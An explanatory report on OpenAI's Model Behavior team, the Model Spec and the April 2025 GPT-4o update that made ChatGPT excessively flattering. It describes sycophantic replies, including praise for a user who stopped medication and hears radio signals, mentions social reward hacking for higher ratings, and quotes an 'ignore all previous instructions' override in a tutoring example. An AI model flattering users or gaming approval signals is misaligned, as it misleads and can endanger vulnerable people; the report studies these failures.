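# OpenAI's Model Behavior team and its 2025 move into post-training

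## How ChatGPT's behavior was set, and by whom, up to early 2025

The Model Behavior team was a research group at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It worked on the tone and personality of OpenAI's models and how readily they agree with users. Joanne Jang founded the team and led it until 2025, when OpenAI merged it into the larger post-training group, which teaches models how to respond to people after they have learned from raw text. TechCrunch, which saw the August 2025 staff memo about the move, put the team at roughly 14 researchers.

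The Model Behavior team had fourteen people, a small number for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it never had sole control over ChatGPT's behavior. Researchers elsewhere in the company worked on the same training, some safety tests could stop a release, and a product group watched what users did. How much the 2025 move changed depends on what the team controlled before it, which in turn depends on which stages of building a chatbot shape its behavior.

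### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

Developers build models such as GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default in early 2025, in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, so it has no settled voice of its own. In post-training, OpenAI gives it one by training it on text formatted as conversations, in which it always plays the same participant. The first edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the company's public document on how its models should behave, calls this participant "the assistant". ChatGPT's personality depends on who writes the assistant's part and how the model learns it.

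OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes two training steps that shape a model's behavior. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, each response is scored, and the model is repeatedly adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

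The scores come from several sources, which OpenAI calls reward signals. In choosing them, the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful, and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight relative to the others, and OpenAI says the model's behavior after training results from both the signals and their weights.

An invented example shows how the weights given to different training signals can change what a model learns. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan and the model produces two replies. The frank one scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for how much users like it, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66, if accuracy counts for 80 percent of the total, but the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, if the two signals count equally. Once the accuracy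 weight falls below 62.5 percent, the model learns to flatter, even though the definition of an accurate answer has not changed. OpenAI's account does not give its real weights or the formula it uses to combine the scores, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

OpenAI also kept changing a model's behavior after releasing it. Between GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the beginning of May 2025, the company released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, often with many small adjustments that staff tested separately and then combined. ChatGPT's manner could therefore change while the model's name stayed the same, even as a result of an adjustment made for a different purpose.

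OpenAI can also change ChatGPT's behavior without training by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Staff can rewrite it in an evening, and OpenAI changed it first when it had to make GPT-4o less flattering in April 2025. Editing the prompt has a weaker effect than training because the model keeps its habits from post-training.

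### Sycophancy and its causes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. The familiar form is praise for bad work, but OpenAI also includes less obvious behavior, such as validating a user's doubts, fueling anger, or urging impulsive actions.

Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and signs of human approval, such as a rater's choice between two answers or a user's thumbs-up, are easy to collect in bulk. Approval often tracks quality, but people also like agreement, and a rater who does not know the right answer is unlikely to mark down a confident wrong one that matches their own opinion. The training procedure has no access to the rater's reasons, so it strengthens agreement whenever agreement earned the high score. OpenAI acknowledges in its own account that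 user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that ChatGPT's makers trained it specifically to flatter because users proved extremely sensitive to honest analysis of their personalities. He said they did this using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This is one man's account from outside OpenAI, and OpenAI describes the excesses of spring 2025 as unintended. The two accounts differ more over intent than mechanism, since in both, users' dislike of candor affects the scores used in training.

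Researchers had identified the risk of sycophancy before OpenAI sent out personality updates to GPT-4o. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, traces the warning to 2021, when a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" that chase human approval above everything else. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

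An earlier, related dispute inside OpenAI concerned Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, which bought access to the company's language model in 2020. Many users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance when she tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, but some colleagues said adults should be free to do what they wanted. The companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told the Times reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The safety and policy staff in this dispute were arguing about what customers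 might do with a model. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the question of what personality OpenAI's own product should have had not yet come up.

### Jang and the Model Behavior team

Jang joined OpenAI in 2021, when it was still a research laboratory of fewer than 200 people, according to a 2026 report by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, *GPT-4o「靈魂」背後的架構師、OpenAI女神宣布離職*. She had studied applied mathematics and computer science at Stanford. At OpenAI she worked on GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E 2, and ChatGPT's voice and memory features. The site calls her the founder of the Model Behavior team, and TechCrunch's report calls her its founding leader, but neither says when the team was founded.

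Around the middle of 2024, the podcast Women In Product introduced Jang as the person who "leads product for model behavior" at OpenAI. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy identifies her as Head of Model Behavior in the spring of 2025, and she has also described herself as leading "model behavior & policy". The function may have begun close to product management and grown into a research team, but these titles could just as well be different descriptions of one job, so they are weak evidence of such a change.

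The reasons for having such a team are easier to document than the date it was formed. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) defines model behavior as the way models respond to input from users, including tone, personality and response length, and calls shaping it a "still nascent science". Models learn their behavior from a broad range of data instead of being programmed line by line. Well-meant goals for that behavior can also conflict. A security company may want made-up phishing emails to train the filters that protect its customers, while a scammer wants the same emails to send. Someone has to decide how the model should handle such cases, and also how long and how friendly its replies should be, which are questions with no set right answer.

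Jang did this publicly in her essays. When OpenAI released image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it relaxed its rules on what users could create, and she explained why in an essay. The developer Simon Willison excerpted it in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). In the excerpt, Jang wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas toward a more precise effort to prevent real-world harm. She added that employees of AI laboratories should not be the ones to decide what people may create.

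Jang discussed ChatGPT's personality in a later essay, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. She thought that how alive a model feels to its users depends a lot on choices OpenAI makes during post-training: which sample answers to reward, which tone to favor and where to draw limits. She wanted ChatGPT to be warm without suggesting that it had an inner life. It could say it was doing well when a user asked, because that is ordinary small talk, and it could use words like "think" and "remember" because they help people without a technical background. But she thought it should have no fictional past, romantic interests or fear of death, since these would invite unhealthy dependence.

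In the essay, Jang, the head of Model Behavior, also acknowledges that OpenAI had not managed to give its models some of the traits it had decided on. When asked whether it is conscious, ChatGPT was supposed to follow the Model Spec and acknowledge that the question is complicated and that there is little agreement about definitions or tests, but the models often just said no. They also apologized more often than intended.

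ChatGPT's manner clearly became warmer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries credit the team with helping, over the years, to change its voice from that of a "prudent robot" to that of a "warm, empathetic friend". OpenAI's documents show the same change. The ten default behaviors that the company listed in May 2024 include an objective point of view, the expression of uncertainty, and kindness in the sense of discouraging hate, but none concerns a warm manner. By February 2025, when OpenAI announced a revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), "Be approachable" had its own heading, and the default style was warm, empathetic and helpful.

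It is harder to establish how much of this was the team's doing. 鉅亨網 repeats some users' affectionate claim that Jang was the mother of GPT-4o and gave the model its soul. By contrast, Jason Wolfe, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, describes very complicated processes in OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), with hundreds of researchers working on model behavior and safety training. His description fits better with what OpenAI has published about how it trains its models, though fewer researchers may have been involved two years earlier.

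### The Model Spec

The Model Spec is the clearest record of what Jang and her colleagues wanted. In Wolfe's account of its origin, he had grown dissatisfied with RLHF while preparing a talk for his job application to OpenAI. A company collects many human judgments, but it is very hard to tell what the data will train a model to do. If the company changes its mind about what it wants, it must collect new judgments. Wolfe argued that models should at some point learn from something more like an employee handbook, as a person does in a new job. A few months later, in 2024, Jang and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, decided to write down how the models should behave and publish the text. Wolfe soon joined them and helped write the first version.

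OpenAI published the Model Spec as a draft on May 8, 2024, and took public comments for two weeks. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, chief executive Sam Altman said one reason for publishing it was that people would be able to tell "when something is a bug vs. a decision". Without a statement of what OpenAI intends, users cannot know whether a preachy refusal or a gushing compliment was deliberate.

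The 2024 text begins with three broad objectives: to assist the developer and the user, benefit humanity, and reflect well on OpenAI. OpenAI describes these as a partial order on preferences, meaning that they determine which of two actions is better only in clear cases. High-stakes matters have rules that neither developers nor users can override, including one that bars instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Much of the remaining guidance consists of defaults, which the model follows unless told otherwise. For example, someone who asks for code might want a chatty answer with an explanation or just code that runs, so OpenAI chooses a starting point that the developer or user can change by asking.

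When instructions conflict, the model should follow what OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI, as the platform, ranks first, followed by the developer, who builds a product on OpenAI's models, and then the user. Text from tools, such as a web page the model has opened, ranks last. The Model Spec itself has the platform's authority, as if it appeared at the start of every conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer of a tutoring app has told the model to give a ninth-grader hints on an algebra problem but never the full solution. The student then tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve it. The model should keep to hints, because the developer outranks the student.

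The revision of February 12, 2025 kept this ranking but changed much of the rest. OpenAI put the text into the public domain and wrote that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, so long as the model does not cause significant harm. It also reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI used early findings in some of the changes but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

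OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places the defaults for tone and style at the lowest level of authority, where they can shift in response to how a user writes, without any explicit instruction. Truthfulness and objectivity are one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override them. ChatGPT may therefore be more playful with a user who jokes, but a user who plainly hopes that his theory is correct should get the same assessment of it as anyone else, however cheerful the wording.

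The first edition was weaker on this point than what followed. One of its defaults was "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which OpenAI illustrated with a user who believes that the Earth is flat. In the ideal version, the model first reports the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, it replies that everyone may have their own beliefs and that it is not there to persuade. OpenAI marked as non-ideal a reply in which the model declines to agree and calls the belief a misconception. The ideal version is not exactly flattery, since the model states the facts once, but it does give way under pressure. OpenAI seems to have had doubts, since it singled out this principle as one it especially wanted comments on.

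The 2025 spec is much firmer. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI asks for critical feedback where appropriate, which it said people had requested. OpenAI also prohibits sycophancy by name because it "erodes trust", and Fortune reported that the prohibition covers subjective questions as well as objective ones. The model should give constructive criticism to a user who wants a critique, and politely correct a user who bases a question on a false statement. Jang said at the time that people should not have to word a prompt carefully just to stop the model from agreeing with them. Wolfe says that white lies are now prohibited too, and recalls, without being quite sure, that some earlier version allowed them.

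### From a written rule to a trained habit

Publishing a rule does not change a model that has already been trained. When OpenAI released the first Model Spec, it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it came from instructions already in use for RLHF. A rule in the spec can affect a model's behavior in several ways, and OpenAI has used more than one.

In the most direct route, data labelers, whom OpenAI also calls AI trainers, read the guidance and produce training data based on it. In the tutoring example, a labeler could write the hint a good tutor would give, and the model would learn to imitate it during supervised fine-tuning. Or the labeler could compare two replies, one with a hint and one with the finished solution, and mark the hint as better. Reinforcement learning would then use that preference to train the model.

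A rule can also become a grader, which is whatever assigns the score. OpenAI's reward signals take into account, among other things, how well responses fit the Model Spec, but the company does not explain how it measures this. It could use a second model that reads the rule and the response together and returns a number. OpenAI would then not need to collect new human judgments whenever the rule changed.

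For reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, OpenAI uses a method it calls deliberative alignment. The model learns the policies as well as the behavior they call for, so it can work out which policy applies and what to do if two conflict. Wolfe says that some of those policies come directly from the language of the spec, and that some of the spec's language comes from the policies.

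For the February 2025 revision, OpenAI also assembled difficult prompts to test how well its models followed each principle in the spec, using models to generate material and experts to review it. Its newer systems followed the spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May. However, OpenAI had written both the rules and the test, and it said that some of the improvement might have come from changes in the policies. One could test for sycophancy in this way by asking the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who is certain of the wrong answer, and counting how often the model changes its reply. The spec prohibited sycophancy, but OpenAI has since acknowledged that its checks before the April 2025 release included no specific evaluation for it.

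The spec also changes in response to training. According to Wolfe, researchers often change how they train a model and then make sure the spec accurately reflects the intention. OpenAI calls the document an interface rather than an implementation, and says it usually describes behavior somewhere between the present and three months ahead. Its primary readers are human, although OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October edition, consists of direct instructions to the model after the overview, apart from marked commentary. Writing the spec thus gave Jang and her co-authors strong influence over the stated aim but less control over the behavior that training produced, as her remark about the consciousness answers illustrates.

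### The neighboring teams

Model Behavior was least clearly separated from post-training. TechCrunch describes the Post Training team as the larger group responsible for improving models after pre-training, which appears to include everything that shapes a chatbot's manner. Schulman, who started the Model Spec with Jang, was the post-training lead, as Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*. Model Behavior probably worked out what a good response looks like, while post-training trained the models to produce it. But Jang writes of post-training decisions as ones that "we" make, and the spec had one author from each team and another, Wolfe, who was on the alignment team by 2026.

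Safety systems, which Johannes Heidecke headed by mid-2025, had a different job. OpenAI's safety evaluations before a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon, and a failure could by itself stop the release. Safety researchers also did some of the work on emotional effects. In the fall of 2024, some of them worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to analyze survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and that voice mode, whose humanlike manner had prompted the study, made no difference. It is unclear from that pattern alone whether heavy use made people worse off or people who were already struggling used ChatGPT more. The two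 groups did talk, since Jang thanks Heidecke in her essay on human-AI relationships for thinking the subject through with her. As of the spring of 2025, OpenAI had not made its research on emotional reliance part of its checks before a release.

The ChatGPT product group had a different measure, how often people used ChatGPT. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track this. Nick Turley, who joined the company in 2022 after working at Dropbox and Instacart and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalls researchers wondering why it would matter whether anyone used the product. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing the update to GPT-4o. His group could use A/B tests, in which a small number of users get a new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's.

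Model Behavior's role in a launch was the "vibe check", OpenAI's informal name for hands-on testing by staff who judge how a model feels to use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the team ran it. OpenAI says the testing is done by experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec, and acknowledges that it involves judgment and taste. These are probably much the same people. Georgetown Law calls one of them, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, but neither account lists the team's members. A bad impression of a model's personality was not formally a reason to stop a release until May 2025, when OpenAI promised to change this after withdrawing the GPT-4o update.

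The only documentation of who has authority over the spec is from March 2026, when OpenAI wrote that any employee can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad set of stakeholders from across the company approves the final version. It is unknown whether Jang needed such broad approval in 2024. The choice of reward signals mattered most in training, and OpenAI says that "we" define them. These accounts leave unclear which group chose the signals or set their weights, and whether Model Behavior could object to a signal before training began.

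## April and May 2025: the flattering GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, found that it made ChatGPT flatter people excessively, and withdrew it within days. Members of the Model Behavior team had tried the update beforehand and thought something was off, but OpenAI released it because users in its trials liked it. The company later described this decision in unusual detail, and employees gave reporters a second account, so the episode is the best evidence of how much the team's opinion counted before it moved into post-training.

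### What OpenAI knew beforehand

About a month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two-part research on people's emotional use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both parts. In one, the researchers studied people who already used ChatGPT's voice mode. To avoid reading private conversations themselves, they had a language model read more than 3 million of them and answer narrow questions, such as whether the user was seeking support or the assistant had used a pet name. Of the 4,076 responses to their survey, 1,743 came from "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day.

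Most power users rarely or never had conversations with emotional signs of this kind. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. In a survey, both the power users and a random sample of voice users seemed sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and the power users reported slightly more distress about them. The respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up, so they may not be typical.

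For the other part, a 28-day trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) gives the full results. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also asked some participants to discuss personal matters and others impersonal ones, and let the rest choose. The two voices had different system prompts, one written to make ChatGPT professional and distant and the other to make it expressive and responsive, so the trial was partly an experiment on personality.

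Participants spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral one and 4.35 with text. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, both voice groups reported less loneliness and less emotional dependence on the chatbot than the text group, but these advantages faded with heavy use. In all the groups, the heaviest users had worse outcomes, including greater dependence. Participants chose how long to talk, so the random assignment does not show whether heavy use caused these outcomes. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

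Phang and colleagues also warned of a danger close to what went wrong in April. Citing earlier research on "social reward hacking", they wrote that an AI could exploit social cues to raise its user ratings, and gave sycophancy as an example. They did not test how sycophantic GPT-4o was.

OpenAI had also received less systematic warnings. In March, Altman and other executives got a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded them to a few lieutenants. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behavior "on our radar". OpenAI did not know how common such conversations were. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological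 distress.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company promised better decisions about when to save memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics. It also mentioned "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that OpenAI published no new benchmark results because it found these improvements harder to quantify.

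Altman announced the update on X on April 25, writing that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", although OpenAI later said that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Altman conceded almost at once that the model praised people too much. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which The Decoder first published on April 26, quotes him as admitting that it "glazes too much" and promising a fix.

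Users were already posting screenshots, and many had tested the model with deliberately silly ideas. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. It told another user that a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). DeepLearning.AI, an education company, collected further examples in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. In one, a user complained that ChatGPT had become too sycophantic, and it answered that noticing this showed more self-awareness than most people have.

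Other replies were alarming. Georgetown Law cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth "so clearly and powerfully". Screenshots like these show that users could provoke such replies, but not how often the model gave them in ordinary use.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday, April 27, to withdraw the update. Late that night, staff rewrote the system prompt as a quick remedy. Willison (2025) published both versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, after a well-known extractor of hidden prompts had obtained them. The rewrite replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly" and avoid "ungrounded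 or sycophantic flattery".

OpenAI confirmed that the old system prompt's line about matching the user's vibe did not cause the sycophancy, according to a correction Willison added to his post. Other observers said the line had been in the prompt since long before the update. The prompt had been suspected for a day or so, after OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin posted that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects and that the company had found an antidote. Georgetown Law still quoted his post in July, after Willison's correction, when explaining how the model became sycophantic. The new prompt wording was a stopgap while OpenAI replaced the model.

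OpenAI began rolling back the update on Monday, April 28. The ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. It reached free users first and paying users on Tuesday. The company published a short explanation that day, and Jang answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. OpenAI published a much longer explanation on May 2.

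### The fault in training

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Jang told Reddit users that the company had not built in enough nuance. Neither statement explained how OpenAI had trained a model to flatter when its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

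The second explanation was more specific. OpenAI had prepared several changes for the update, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory, and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured.

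An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose a reply's total training score is its primary score plus *w* times its thumbs score, where the thumbs score predicts how much users will like the reply and *w* is the weight the company gives that prediction. A candid reply to a bad business plan has a primary score of 0.80 and a thumbs score of 0.50. A flattering reply has 0.60 and 0.90. The candid reply is 0.20 ahead on the primary score and 0.40 behind on the thumbs score, so its overall lead is 0.20 − 0.40*w*. The flattering reply wins when *w* is above 0.5.

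Now suppose that *w* starts at zero and three groups of engineers each propose a change that raises it by 0.2.

| Changes in the model | *w* | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Two | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Three | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Each group tests its own change, sees that the candid reply still wins by 0.12, and reports no problem. The candid reply stays ahead with two changes together. With all three, training starts to reward flattery, although nobody has altered the primary score. Engineers who recorded only which reply won would get no warning before the third change, but measuring the candid reply's lead would show them that it fell from 0.20 to 0.12 after the first.

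The real effects of memory and fresher data were more complicated than extra weight on a thumbs score, and OpenAI has not explained what each contributed. It says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Where memory does make it worse, the reason may be that a model that remembers a user's opinions has more to agree with. Training also adjusts the model over many replies, so flattery would gradually become more common rather than take over at an exact threshold.

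It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was. Commenting on the May 2 post, Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. But in its first explanation, OpenAI mentioned thumbs ratings among the signals it normally uses to teach models how to apply the Model Spec. The update may have changed how the ratings entered the reward, or how much they counted.

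Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to the exchanges that users liked. Chief research officer Mark Chen said much the same in *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI*, a July podcast episode from OpenAI (2025). These accounts fit the May 2 explanation if the thumbs reward caused most of the flattery and the other changes added to it.

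### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tried those on some users in A/B tests. A version that staff came to call HH did best. The Model Behavior team did its vibe check only after these tests, so any objection had to outweigh HH's good result.

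The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. HH generally did well on them, including those that tested behavior, but none specifically measured sycophancy. These checks did not yet include OpenAI's research on emotional reliance or on mirroring, in which a model copies the user's manner or feelings.

OpenAI could have used existing tests, since Georgetown Law lists two public datasets on sycophancy, one of them from Anthropic, but it is less certain that they would have caught this fault. The research Georgetown Law describes mostly tests whether a model accepts a false statement or adopts the user's political views. A model could pass such a test and still gush over the idea of a soggy cereal café. A suitable evaluation would have needed to include weak ideas and bad writing, and to score how candid the model was about them.

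OpenAI had known for some time that it was poor at measuring changes of this kind. In its release notes for the August 2024 GPT-4o update, it wrote that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it was still researching how to measure and describe behavior improvements in detail. So it had already released a personality change largely because people liked it.

The safety evaluations could have stopped the launch, but they mostly dealt with malicious users, not people who sincerely ask for an opinion on a business plan or describe a delusion. OpenAI separately tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health, but flattery can do damage in conversations that do not look high-stakes at the start. It also had some evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. For its most advanced models, it checked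 for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which have little to do with excessive praise.

The A/B tests picked up an effect of flattery, but OpenAI counted it as a success. The company compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. It had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-ups, then used thumbs-ups to judge whether HH was better. Any tendency of users to reward flattery affected both the training and the test, so a good result showed that the training had worked as designed but could not reveal a mistake in the design.

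Usage data had a similar weakness. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. People may return because a product is useful or because they have come to depend on it, and the trial with MIT had just linked longer daily use to greater dependence. In the July podcast episode, OpenAI leaders said they do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT but care about long-term retention, such as whether someone comes back three months later. But HH's reported advantage was in daily returns, and its trial presumably lasted weeks at most.

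The trial was also small, and its averages may have hidden the problem. Chen, praising the company for picking up the issue early, said that only a small fraction of ChatGPT's power users flagged the flattery, while many ordinary users did not notice it. If he was right, most people in an A/B test would have missed it too, and their approval would have outweighed the complaints of the few who noticed.

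### What the vibe check found

OpenAI and its employees describe the hands-on testing differently. In the May 2 post, OpenAI says some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

A member of Model Behavior told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said the HH version felt off. The reporters describe it as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

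Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI denies only that testers explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and it acknowledges in the same sentence that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The team could have discussed sycophancy on Slack while its formal feedback mentioned only tone. Excessive validation is a matter of tone, so different people may have described the same complaint differently. The reporters do not date the Slack channel, but their narrative places it before the launch decision.

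Even so, OpenAI's account suggests that the testers were only vaguely uneasy. If the employees are right, some testers had identified the fault, which would make the decision to overrule them harder to defend.

Some summaries of the episode go beyond the evidence. DeepLearning.AI says the testers had been told to focus on tone and style, but OpenAI says only that some testers were more concerned about those aspects. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* claims that Model Behavior "warned against the release". The article summarizes an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that the team criticized HH, but not that it asked the company to cancel the launch.

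OpenAI says it had to choose between withholding the update because of the testers' subjective impressions and launching it because the evaluations and A/B tests looked good. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who decided. Turley was overseeing the update, but that does not establish that he gave the final approval. Georgetown Law was still asking in July who had been accountable for the decision. Model Behavior evidently had a chance to object, but objecting could not stop the release.

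OpenAI had some good reasons for the decision. A vibe check depends on the taste of a few employees, and users disagree about what personality they like. Jang said on Reddit that some people found the outgoing, emoji-filled GPT-4o creative and even inspiring, while others cringed. If staff could block every update they disliked, ChatGPT would reflect their preferences more than its users'. OpenAI also saw releases as easy to undo. In the podcast episode, its leaders compared ChatGPT to software that the company updates often and rolls back when something doesn't work.

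That argument is weaker for a product that 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it could not take back the advice people had already received. The testers were also expressing more than a preference about style, because the published Model Spec had a rule against flattery. The team was in effect reporting a possible breach of that rule, and OpenAI had no measurement of its own to check the report.

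### Which version came back

OpenAI said it had restored an earlier GPT-4o with more balanced behavior but did not identify the version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was a version from late March, known internally as GG. DeepLearning.AI says it was gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from the previous November.

OpenAI's release notes support the March version. On April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had "reverted the most recent update", and the update before that one dates from March 27. Going back to November would also have undone the January and March updates. The November date may have come from OpenAI's API. When OpenAI released the March update, it had not yet added the improvements to an API version with a fixed date in its name, so developers who wanted a dated GPT-4o probably still had to use an older one.

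The rollback removed the most extreme version of GPT-4o but returned ChatGPT's users to the March version, GG, which also flattered people. Altman wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

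It also affects how much harm can be attributed to the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for less than a week, so it cannot by itself explain conversations that went on for weeks or months. These cases do not prove that flattery caused the crises, but if it contributed, some of that flattery must have come from the versions before and after HH.

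### The commitments of May 2

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback, to revise its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to let users choose from several default personalities. Jang told Reddit users that OpenAI was developing more detailed measures of sycophancy, which would have to distinguish support from uncritical agreement. She considered system prompts too blunt to teach a model something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully, and said the company was relying more on training.

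The May 2 post dealt mainly with how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. It said that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and it made these further commitments:

- OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release.
- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model early and give direct feedback.
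- Spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would develop better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, beyond areas such as safety and conflicting instructions, where it already had extensive ones.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for personal advice far more than a year earlier. It said it had not made this use a primary focus, but would now make it a more meaningful part of its safety work.

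The first commitment was the most important for Model Behavior. OpenAI promised to block launches on the basis of qualitative signals or indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This was almost exactly the situation with HH. Under such a rule, the testers' concerns could have stopped the update without anyone having to quantify them first.

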